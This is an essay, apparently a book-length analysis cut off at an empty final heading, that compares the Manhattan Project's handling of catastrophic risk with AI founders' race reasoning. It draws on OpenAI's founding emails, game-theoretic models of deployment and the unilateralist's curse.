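In 1942 Arthur Compton directed the University of Chicago laboratory that was to build the first nuclear reactor, or "pile", under Fermi's scientific leadership. The reactor was meant to show that a controlled chain reaction was possible and that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb. Compton had found a site in a forest nearly 30 miles southwest of the city, according to Argonne National Laboratory's own history. But construction difficulties made the site unusable, so the scientists moved the experiment to a squash court under the unused stands of Stagg Field, the university's football ground.

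Nobody had ever run a reactor. Fermi's calculations gave reasonable assurance that the reaction would not run out of control, but an error could have endangered a crowded city. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Compton went ahead without informing the supervising scientific committee or General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the whole project. When they found out, Groves and a group of scientists including Oppenheimer spent several days reviewing the plan. They concluded that the experiment posed little danger, rested on sound theory and would probably lead to plutonium. The reactor ran without an accident on 2 December 1942.

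Compton did not ask the university's president, Robert Hutchins, either. Hutchins was responsible for the university, not for winning the war, so he would have had good reason to refuse even if the experiment was right for the country as a whole. A defender of Compton could argue that the decision should not have gone to someone who could see only part of what was at stake, but this defence lets a project leader leave out anyone who is likely to object. The people living around Stagg Field could not object because secrecy kept them from knowing about the experiment.

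The review by Groves and the scientists was a real check, because they could have stopped the reactor and they finished before it ran. But it happened only because they discovered what Compton was doing, and they wanted the bomb as much as he did. They were better placed to notice a mistake in Fermi's physics than to ask whether the time saved by building in the city was worth any danger to its residents.

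Wigner and Compton both took the bomb very seriously, but this led them to treat other people's authority differently. Wigner thought the matter too grave for a few physicists to handle alone, while Compton treated the choice of site as his own to make. We therefore can't tell from a founder's sense of responsibility whether the founder will consult anyone.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

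In the summer of 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out the theory of the bomb. Teller described a more powerful weapon in which a fission explosion would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused (joined together) and released energy. He then asked whether the heat might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If such a reaction spread through the atmosphere, it would kill everyone.

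Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan, where Compton was on holiday. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates this visit to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates it to the summer of 1942. The earlier date fits better with the recollections of Hans Bethe, who attended the Berkeley meeting and later headed theoretical physics at Los Alamos. By Compton's account, he and Oppenheimer decided that they had to continue because Germany might be building a bomb, and that the scientists would work out the risk of ignition in the meantime.

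A fusion reaction in air would spread like an ordinary fire, which goes out if each burning patch loses heat faster than it produces it. The energy would come from nitrogen nuclei colliding and fusing, and X-rays would carry much of it away because air is transparent to them. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the bomb makes the air. Bethe checked Teller's calculation, found unjustified assumptions in it and concluded that ignition was "just incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in a 1991 interview included in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). He said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, and that Emil Konopinski later did much better calculations.

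Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946. They divided the rate at which hot air loses energy by the rate at which fusion produces it, and called the result the safety factor. A value above 1 means that the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made a generous estimate from the size of the nuclei, and the safety factor still stayed above 1. The lowest value was about 1.6, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan prints. It occurred at tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit, far hotter than any weapon the scientists were considering could make the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary as saying that a self-propagating reaction is not "likely" to start, which is weaker than saying that it cannot.

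The scientists wrote the report the year after they exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945, and ended it by calling further work "highly desirable". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites this sentence as evidence that they went ahead with the test while the question was still open, but a sentence written afterwards can't show what they believed before it. Better evidence for Häggström's point is that nobody had measured the fusion of nitrogen when the bomb went off. Teller also told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. But he was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so it suited him to make the earlier test look riskier.

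The figure people usually quote comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million. Horgan instead reports a calculated chance of slightly less than one in three million. His figure is about nine times smaller, and it is an estimate of the danger rather than a limit on how much danger to accept. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word.

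Bethe rejected the idea of a threshold. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. If that is right, Compton could hardly have checked them against a limit of three in a million. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how anyone decided to go ahead with Trinity.

Bethe's certainty may have grown over the years. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and playing down how concerned people had been in 1945. Others think people exaggerate the danger. In a forum post during the 2026 debate over slowing AI, Zhao says that calculations ruled out Teller's theory and that the physicists did not test the bomb while unsure whether it would kill everyone.

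Bethe and Zhao are right that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke report that the rate was lower than Teller's group had assumed. But the people deciding in 1945 did not have those measurements and had to judge how far to trust a calculation. Suppose that one careful calculation in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and that one in 100 of those mistakes hides a real danger. The remaining risk is then one in a million, even if the calculated risk is zero.

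A second argument that relies on different assumptions can lower this remaining risk. Bethe gave one in a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished as Bethe (2020). He pointed out that the material around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so it must react less often than material in stars.

The evidence suggests that the physicists took the danger seriously when Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, investigated it and had good reasons to stop worrying. It doesn't support the popular picture that they accepted known odds of ending the world. However, they alone decided, on behalf of everyone, that their reasons were good enough.

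### The German bomb that did not exist

The case for hurrying depended on the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. That fear was reasonable in 1939, because German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin and the German army soon began to support uranium research. But Nautilus reports that Germany never pursued a bomb with conviction. When physicists led by Werner Heisenberg presented the possibility to the German leadership in 1942, they doubted they could deliver a weapon in time to affect the war, and the money went to the V-2 rocket instead. If this account is right, Compton had no serious German rival when his reactor ran that December, though he had no good way of knowing it.

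Part of the belief came from imagining what a capable enemy would do. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing", but worked on it because he assumed that German scientists would have come to the same conclusions as the Americans. It is natural to assume this about a rival whose work is secret. But people who do so will see the rival as more dangerous after each advance of their own, and can feel greater urgency without learning anything new about the enemy.

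The Germans had also considered a danger similar to the one that alarmed Oppenheimer. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and getting no clear answer. He wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. According to Nautilus, this concern was not why Germany held back, so it does not prove that the Nazi leaders were more careful than the Americans.

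By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned from captured German papers that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but the work continued. Others later argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning, in the Franck Report and a petition that Szilard organised. The war with Japan was still going on, and the government had already paid for enormous factories that were close to producing enough material for a weapon. Curiosity probably mattered too. Oppenheimer's remark that people argue about what to do with a discovery only after the technical success fits these months better than it fits 1939.

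Some of the project's leaders also held a version of the duty that never depended on Germany. In *Atomic Quest*, Compton called Groves a classic example of a patriot. According to the passage in CERN Courier, Compton asked him whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind must come first, but challenged Compton to name any agency that could do more for it than the United States. Someone who believes this can go on thinking that an American bomb serves humanity after the German threat has gone. Because the duty feels the same, they may not notice that the reason for it has changed and that the new reason needs its own evidence.

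### From averting an evil to imposing a risk

A defender of the scientists' decisions might argue as follows:

1. A great evil threatens: Germany may build an atomic bomb and win the war with it.
2. Building the bomb first would avert that evil.
3. The risk from building is smaller than the evil.
4. Therefore the builders may impose that risk on other people.

The first two premises are matters of probability. Germany might not have built a bomb, and an American bomb could only have deterred the use of a German one or ended the war sooner. The important question is how much building the bomb lowered the chance of a German victory.

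The third premise compares this reduction with the risk, so it depends on how bad each outcome is. Buck quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Compton clearly thought extinction worse than a Nazi victory, but setting a limit on the risk requires some idea of how much worse. Suppose building the bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points and the test carried a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. In expected value, the test would then be worth the risk unless extinction was more than about 33,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory (0.1 divided by 0.000003).

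People disagree about that ratio largely because they disagree about how much future generations count. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them means an expected 7,000 deaths, far fewer than the war killed in an average day. Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 million billion people could live on earth in the future. If they count equally, the same chance means an expected 30 billion deaths, which no plausible benefit from the bomb could justify. Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He gives no acceptable figure for the risk of extinction from AI, but says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

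The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström objects that companies might apply such a limit to one release after another. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them.

The risks of atomic tests did not accumulate in quite this way, because one safe explosion was good evidence that others of the same size would be safe. It was weaker evidence about much larger bombs, and Wiescher and Langanke report that the estimated safety margin shrank as the weapons got larger.

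Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion still requires a claim about who may decide. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, who can say no. Häggström complains that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a dangerous AI system might kill. The atomic scientists did not ask the public either, but they had a stronger reason than saving five minutes, and they could not have told the public without also telling Germany.

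However, requiring consent from every individual is too strict, because giving everyone a veto would prevent any large project that affected many people. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's reply that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out of it. Häggström's own answer is democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where the risk is a central issue.

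The bomb project had only limited consent from the people it endangered. Americans had elected Roosevelt, who approved the research, and elected governments impose danger on their citizens in wartime, for example by conscripting them. But the voters did not know the project existed. Roosevelt's authority also justifies a reactor in Chicago better than it justifies a test that might have burned the air over Brazil or India, where nobody had voted for him.

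Another objection is that the argument treats causing harm and failing to prevent it as equivalent. If the reactor had gone out of control, Compton would have helped to kill people in Chicago. If Germany had built a bomb while he waited for a safer site, he would have failed to prevent deaths that somebody else caused. Many moral philosophers hold that killing is harder to justify than letting people die. For instance, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though five deaths are worse than one. If these philosophers are right, the evil to be prevented has to be much larger than the risk.

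Compton's defender can reply that the surgeon's victim gains nothing, whereas the bomb was supposed to protect the people of Chicago along with the rest of the country. This is a fair point about the country as a whole, but it is less convincing about the people near Stagg Field, who bore more of the danger than other Americans for the same protection. It doesn't apply to the people the bombs killed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, at least 150,000 by Nautilus's count, because the project never set out to protect them.

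The argument also changes when the threat disappears. Once the Allies knew that Germany had no bomb, building their own could no longer lower the chance of a Nazi atomic victory, so that reason could no longer justify any risk. Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test. The builders could still argue that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, but this was a smaller benefit than preventing Nazi rule over much of the world. If it was worth a hundredth as much, the highest acceptable risk of ignition should also have fallen to a hundredth of its former level. A fixed limit like the one Buck attributed to Compton does not change with the benefit.

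## The belief that one is a safer builder than one's rivals

The atomic scientists hurried because they feared a German bomb, while the founders of AI companies have mostly feared one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began with people who did not trust an existing laboratory to build advanced AI and expected to do it better.

Founders who believe they are safer builders than their rivals usually also accept the *replacement argument*, that abstaining changes nothing because somebody else would build the technology anyway. A founder who accepts both can conclude that building is a duty. One who accepts only the replacement argument may think building is harmless, but has no reason to think it does any good. Without that argument, a founder who expects to build more safely than rivals has no reason to build something dangerous that nobody else would build.

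### Whom each company was founded against

DeepMind had no comparable rival when Demis Hassabis co-founded it in 2010. In his Council on Foreign Relations talk, Sebastian Mallaby said the investor Peter Thiel got half the company for $2 million because nobody else was crazy enough to fund it. Mallaby also said every early AI laboratory began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. At DeepMind, this worry was about the technology rather than a competitor.

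Elon Musk learned of the danger of AI from Hassabis. By Mallaby's account, Musk told him that settling Mars was the most important project in the world, because people could go there if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computing power, and sold the company to Google in early 2014.

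Sam Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman did not explain why Google should not be first. A month later he proposed to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with a foundation owning the technology. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what to do when it was unclear how to use it for the good of the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

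Musk was more explicit about the rival, DeepMind. On the day OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, he told the team that they were hopelessly outgunned but had "right on our side". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Tom's Hardware, he also worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, had wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company.

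Within two years the other founders had similar fears about Musk. OpenAI (2024) says that in autumn 2017 he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive in a planned for-profit company. It says the others refused because giving one person control of the technology would go against the mission. Musk's liaison with the company, Shivon Zilis, had sent him notes in August that support this account. The only non-negotiable point in them was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. Musk left in February 2018. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Entrepreneur, he put its chance of success at zero and planned to build a competitor inside his car company, Tesla.

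Anthropic's founders defined themselves against OpenAI, which they left over safety and after struggles over power and credit. Their strategic reason is reported second-hand by the finance researcher David Tan, who writes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that Dario Amodei has argued that the company must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards.

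Musk started xAI in March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that by then he was complaining about what had become of OpenAI, which he had hoped would be a counterweight to Google. Tan quotes him as saying that his goal was a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would not do so.

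The emails show what these founders told one another, but not necessarily what motivated them. Altman was asking Musk, a rich man, for help, and had reason to choose arguments Musk would like. OpenAI also selected and published some of the emails to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. The trial did not settle whose account was right. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), and he said he would appeal.

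### The argument at its strongest

The reasoning these founders share has four premises:

1. If we don't build it, a rival will.
2. The technology is safer in our hands than in the rival's.
3. Going first will prevent the rival's version or make it safer.
4. Our joining in will neither speed up the race nor make us less careful.

If all four are true, building makes the world safer. Suppose the rival's version has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the founder's has a 5% chance. With about eight billion people alive, replacing the rival's version with the founder's saves 400 million lives in expectation. The founder only has to be better than whoever would otherwise build it, not especially wise or good. Someone who could make that difference but declined to avoid taking part in a dangerous project would be putting a clean conscience ahead of many lives.

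A laboratory may also have to be near the front of AI development to be useful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out this case fairly. Research on keeping AI under control may depend on having the most capable systems, because results from weaker ones may not carry over and because capable systems may be able to do some of the research themselves.

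Governments also listen to a leading founder. Mallaby credits Hassabis with giving the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, the idea for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, to which Britain invited China. Mallaby concedes that the summit produced no concrete result, though it started a conversation between governments. He doubts that things would improve if Hassabis left for a professorship in theoretical physics.

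### Would a rival build it anyway?

In 2015 it was clear that Google would keep trying, but not that it would succeed. In February 2016, Musk guessed that the chance of Google's DeepMind succeeding within two or three years was probably above 10% but might not exceed 50%. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Overestimating them is sensible for a company that wants to win, but it is incautious for a founder deciding how much danger to impose on the public, because the founder will accept more danger the more certain a rival's success seems.

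Founders can now be almost sure that other AI companies will carry on without them. They can be less sure of this about China, which Altman and Amodei have both invoked as a rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mallaby spent eight days there in March 2026 meeting AI researchers and was surprised to find that they cared about safety. This is only an impression from a book tour, and he also regards the Chinese companies as serious competitors.

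The case for building first also depends on when the rival would finish. If the rival would build the same thing ten years later, waiting leaves ten more years for safety research and for governments to act. "Somebody will build it eventually" therefore supports building now much less than "somebody will build it next year" does, though founders often switch between the two claims.

### Are the founders safer?

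OpenAI's founders had built nothing when they decided that they would be safer than Google, so their confidence rested on their intentions and on their plan for a non-profit with no duty to make money for investors. Altman also proposed requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. These plans dealt with who would control AI and for what purpose, but did not show that OpenAI's engineers would be any better than Google's at keeping a system under control.

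A company can be safer in one respect while being more dangerous in another. Musk feared that a single person would rule through AI, and he wanted to prevent this by spreading the technology widely. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the published emails warned him that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He thought it was fine not to share the science, though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup". The founders therefore already expected to give up some of the openness that attracted outsiders to OpenAI. They did not entirely hide this, since Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology.

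The comparisons that founders made when they started their companies could all be true. OpenAI might have been safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI might both have been safer than OpenAI. But nobody independent had checked these claims. Amodei's was the best informed, because he had worked on AI safety for years and had seen OpenAI from the inside, though he had also fallen out with the people he was judging.

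### Does going first stop the rival?

Going first could stop a rival if the first AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. Some people expect this because an AI that can improve itself might pull away from its competitors very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would allow the winner to dominate the losers completely. Mallaby doesn't believe it would. He says that even if the software improved that fast, people would still have to build data centres, supply them with electricity and fit the AI into the work of one law firm after another.

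So far, taking the lead in AI has not stopped rivals from competing. DeepMind's lead in 2015 provoked Musk and Altman to start a competitor. After OpenAI surprised Google with ChatGPT, Google merged its two AI laboratories and, in Mallaby's judgement, overtook OpenAI within two and a half years. None of these products was AGI, so a later breakthrough might still be decisive, but a founder who counts on that has no precedent for it in this industry.

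A founder can also try to make rivals safer by example. Amodei hopes to do this, arguing that a careful company's success will lead others to copy its safety practices. Mallaby doubts that laboratory leaders have much power over safety, because the world is no safer if one or two laboratories are safe and the other eight are not. He thinks governments have to impose standards on all of them. Amodei's hope is also in some tension with the claim that a rival will build recklessly whatever its competitors do, since a rival who can learn safety practices from a competitor might also agree to slow down if the competitor did.

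### Does joining in speed up the race?

OpenAI's founding emails contain a good deal of evidence that its founders felt pressure to compete with DeepMind. On the morning of OpenAI's announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to the new recruits, and he asked Musk to approve raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and warned that without the best people it would be "whipped by Deepmind".

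In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It had to get the best results every year, expand from 600 to 5,000 specialised chips, hire many more people and secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware. None of the four was safety research, though the same message reported progress in defending image-recognition systems against inputs designed to fool them. Meeting these needs would give OpenAI "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions as perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit to government project.

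OpenAI affected its rival DeepMind more slowly. Mallaby says that DeepMind was "super chill" about the newcomer for years. But after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told him that OpenAI had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". Google might have released a chatbot even if OpenAI had never existed. Still, a founder who assumes that a new competitor will leave the race unchanged is ignoring what happened after OpenAI entered it.

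### Tan's model of the saviour premium

Tan models how the safer-builder belief changes a decision to deploy. Two developers are close to AGI. The first to deploy, called the leader, pays an entry cost I. With probability π, the AI is safe, and the leader wins a prize V while the follower wins nothing. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster and each developer loses D.

When both are equally safe, their expected payoffs are:

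- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves πV − I. The disaster term cancels because holding back gives the developer no protection, so the developer prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible the disaster would be. Similarly, two equally good drivers on a bus can't use the risk of a crash to decide which of them should drive, because both will be aboard. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

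With an entry cost of 10, a disaster cost of 100 and a 95% chance of safety, the developer deploys once the prize reaches 10.5. But the prize would have to reach 15.8 for deployment to break even compared with a world in which nobody deploys, because that comparison includes the expected cost of disaster. Tan calls the range between the two numbers the "suicide region". Developers in this range deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed.

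Now suppose that the founder believes the rival is less safe. The leader's chance of success is π_self and the follower has to live with π_rival, so the disaster terms no longer cancel. The advantage of leading becomes:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the *saviour premium*, the extra reason to deploy first that comes from thinking oneself safer. If the founder's chance of safety is 95% and the rival's is 90%, the premium is 100 × 0.05, or 5. The founder now deploys at a prize of 5.3, about half the earlier figure. At that prize, leading and following are each worth minus 10. The founder expects to do harm by deploying, but no more than the rival would do.

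The effect grows with the founder's fear:

| Cost of disaster (D) | Trigger if both are equally safe | Trigger if the founder feels safer | Break-even if nobody else deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| 200 | 10.5 | 0 | 21.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | −42.1 | 63.2 |

When D is 1,000, the premium is 50, five times the entry cost. The trigger is then negative, so the founder would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The founder who most fears disaster therefore deploys earliest, and better evidence of how bad a disaster would be leads this founder to deploy sooner rather than stop.

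The premium is reasonable if the founder really is safer and the rival really is about to deploy, because going first then lowers the danger. The founder goes wrong in applying it if the belief is false or if racing lowers safety. If each developer wrongly thinks the other is less safe, both are ready to deploy at 5.3, and deployment comes earlier with no gain in safety.

Under Tan's formula for safety, racing can easily erase the advantage of being the safer builder. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly (π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time and λ the speed of learning). Reaching 95% therefore takes about 30% longer than reaching 90%. A founder who starts when the rival does but deploys first has less time for this research, so must learn more than 30% faster to reach 95% if the rival would have reached 90%. Tan's calculation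 of the premium leaves this out because it holds both builders' values of π fixed.

The premium also weakens one of Tan's remedies. He shows that if the winner had to share the prize equally, equally safe developers would have no reason to go first. But sharing the prize doesn't remove the wish to save the world, so with D at 1,000, the founder in the example would still deploy at any prize. A penalty for unsafe deployment works better. Tan recommends a penalty of twice D, which would raise this founder's trigger from below zero to about 63. He admits that nobody could post that much money in advance, but even a smaller penalty would help.

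The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the founder doesn't. Tan defends it by saying he is modelling the end of a race already under way. That is reasonable for two companies with finished systems, but founders decide to start a laboratory years before there is anything to deploy. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the situation before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a disaster would exceed the gain from going first.

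### The replacement argument with numbers

Whether building is safer depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead. With the same odds, the danger is 5% if the founder builds and thereby stops the rival. If the founder abstains, the danger is 10% multiplied by the chance that the rival goes ahead. Building is therefore safer only if that chance is above 50%. If it is 40%, for instance, abstaining leaves a danger of 4%, so building increases the danger even if the founder is the safer builder.

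Putting this chance into Tan's model changes his result. When the rival is certain to deploy, the founder's trigger is 5.3. At 50% it is 10.5, the same as if the founder had no safety advantage, and at zero it is 15.8. Below 50%, greater fear has the usual effect of making the founder wait for a larger prize. Whether fear makes a founder hurry or hold back therefore depends on how likely the founder thinks the rival is to deploy.

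A founder who is safer than a rival can still increase the danger by entering if the rival builds anyway. Suppose the founder's technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the rival's has a 10% chance, and the risks are independent. If both build, the chance of a disaster is 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), compared with 10% if only the rival builds. If the rival would otherwise be certain to build, the founder's entry lowers the danger only if it has more than about a 47% chance of stopping them. If the rival would otherwise have an 80% chance of building, that chance must be above about 61%.

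A founder who instead expects to make the rival safer must cut the rival's risk from 10% to below about 5.3% just to offset the risk the founder adds. The two risks might not be independent, since laboratories using similar methods could share a flaw, and the total would then be somewhat lower than 14.5%. But even if the founder's system failed only when the rival's did, the total would be 10%, the same as if the founder had stayed out.

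Some people would object to the replacement argument even if its forecasts were right, because a person who helps to endanger others is responsible for doing so, whether or not somebody else was ready to step in. Otherwise, everyone in a large enough group of willing builders could claim that their own part made no difference. Each founder may be right that their own departure would not stop AI, even though all of them leaving together would at least delay it.

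### Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

Hans Bethe, whose calculations had reassured the atomic bomb's builders about the risk of igniting the atmosphere, publicly opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1950. After the Korean War began that June, he changed his mind and returned to weapons work at Los Alamos. He later explained that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, and that by being there he might still be a force for disarmament. He also said he had hoped the weapon would prove impossible.

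Bethe was not a founder. The government had already decided to go ahead and he could not have stopped it, so the replacement argument, that others would do the work without him, was stronger in his case than in a founder's. Other physicists could do the calculations, though perhaps more slowly. The Soviet Union was also expected to build the weapon, and it did, even though the United States went first. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb containing fusion fuel nine months later. Both countries then had the weapon, so the danger from the American program should be added to the danger from the Soviet one.

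He did some good from the inside, as he had hoped. He became an influential government adviser and helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Yet he came to doubt his decision. He said that his reasoning had seemed logical, but that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. In 1995 he called on scientists in all countries to stop working on new nuclear weapons. Appealing to all scientists answers the replacement argument, because if they all stopped, nobody would be left to replace them.

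### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. Their argument is about national self-interest, but they say it also undermines the moral case for racing, which depends on one side's victory being much better for the world.

They first set out the view they oppose, using numbers that show only how each side ranks the outcomes. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, even though both would do better if both held back than if both raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is why people describe the race as a trap.

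They reply that this ranking leaves out much of the danger of racing. Besides losing control of AI, they list its use by a small group to seize power, a war that one country starts to stop another from getting AGI first, a collapse after many smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems through competition. They class each as a risk of at least 100 million deaths or comparable harm. A careful developer can reduce the chance of losing control of its own system, but it is much less clear that its care would prevent a war, since a rival might start one out of fear of losing to any developer, however careful.

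Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of both sides racing from 2 to 1. Racing is still better if the rival races, but holding back is now better when the chance of that is below 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They add that each side can influence the other through cooperation and deterrence.

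Tan could answer that cooperation comes too late once both sides are close to deploying. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Companies are less able than governments to arrange cooperation because they can't sign treaties or inspect a foreign laboratory, but they do affect what rivals expect. If a founder tells the public that the other side will never stop, and builds faster because of it, the other side has a reason to keep building.

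## Overconfidence in one's own judgement and goodness

A founder who goes ahead because they believe a rival would be worse is trusting their own judgement of both the technology and themselves. They may overestimate their skill or their chances of success. Being sure that their motives are good may also make them question their plans less, or resist anyone who tries to overrule them.

A group can also take too many risks when nobody in it is overconfident. If any member can act alone, the one who acts will usually be the one who happened to make the most favourable estimate. Correcting each person's overconfidence would not remove this selection effect.

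### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this selection problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several people could alone do something that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but they disagree about whether the act would be good. One of their examples is the rancher Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

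In the paper's model, an act has a true value V, which is the same whoever does it. Nobody knows V. Each of N people makes an independent estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one person acts is:

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that the true value is −1, so nobody should act, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person acts wrongly only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five people avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one acts wrongly 58% of the time. With ten people, the figure is 82%.

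Nobody in this example is biased, because overestimates are no more common than underestimates and the average estimate is correct. But the people who act estimated the value at about 0.5 on average, which is 1.5 too high. Someone who met only them might think they were optimistic by nature, although their errors came from the same distribution as everyone else's.

A real bias makes the problem worse. The table shows what happens if everyone also overrates the act by half a unit.

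| People able to act | Chance of a wrongful act, no bias | Chance if everyone overrates the act by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

These figures assume people make their errors independently. If ten founders have read the same books and learned from the same teachers, they may share many of their mistakes. If they shared all of them, the group of ten would act wrongly no more often than one person would.

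The same mathematics explains why the winner of an auction tends to overpay. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the other participants may include everyone in the world with any interest in the item. None of them would pay as much as the winner, which is evidence about what the item is worth. A founder can likewise treat other people's restraint as evidence, provided they could have built the technology and held back because they thought it was a bad idea.

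The curse applies less neatly to a founder who joins a race. In the model, one person's decision makes a difference only if everybody else refrains, whereas the replacement argument assumes that somebody else will go ahead. The model also assumes that the act has the same value whoever does it, but founders who think they are safer than their rivals deny this. The model therefore fits the first person to attempt something dangerous better than the founders of OpenAI, who knew that Google was already trying.

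### Whether to defer to the group

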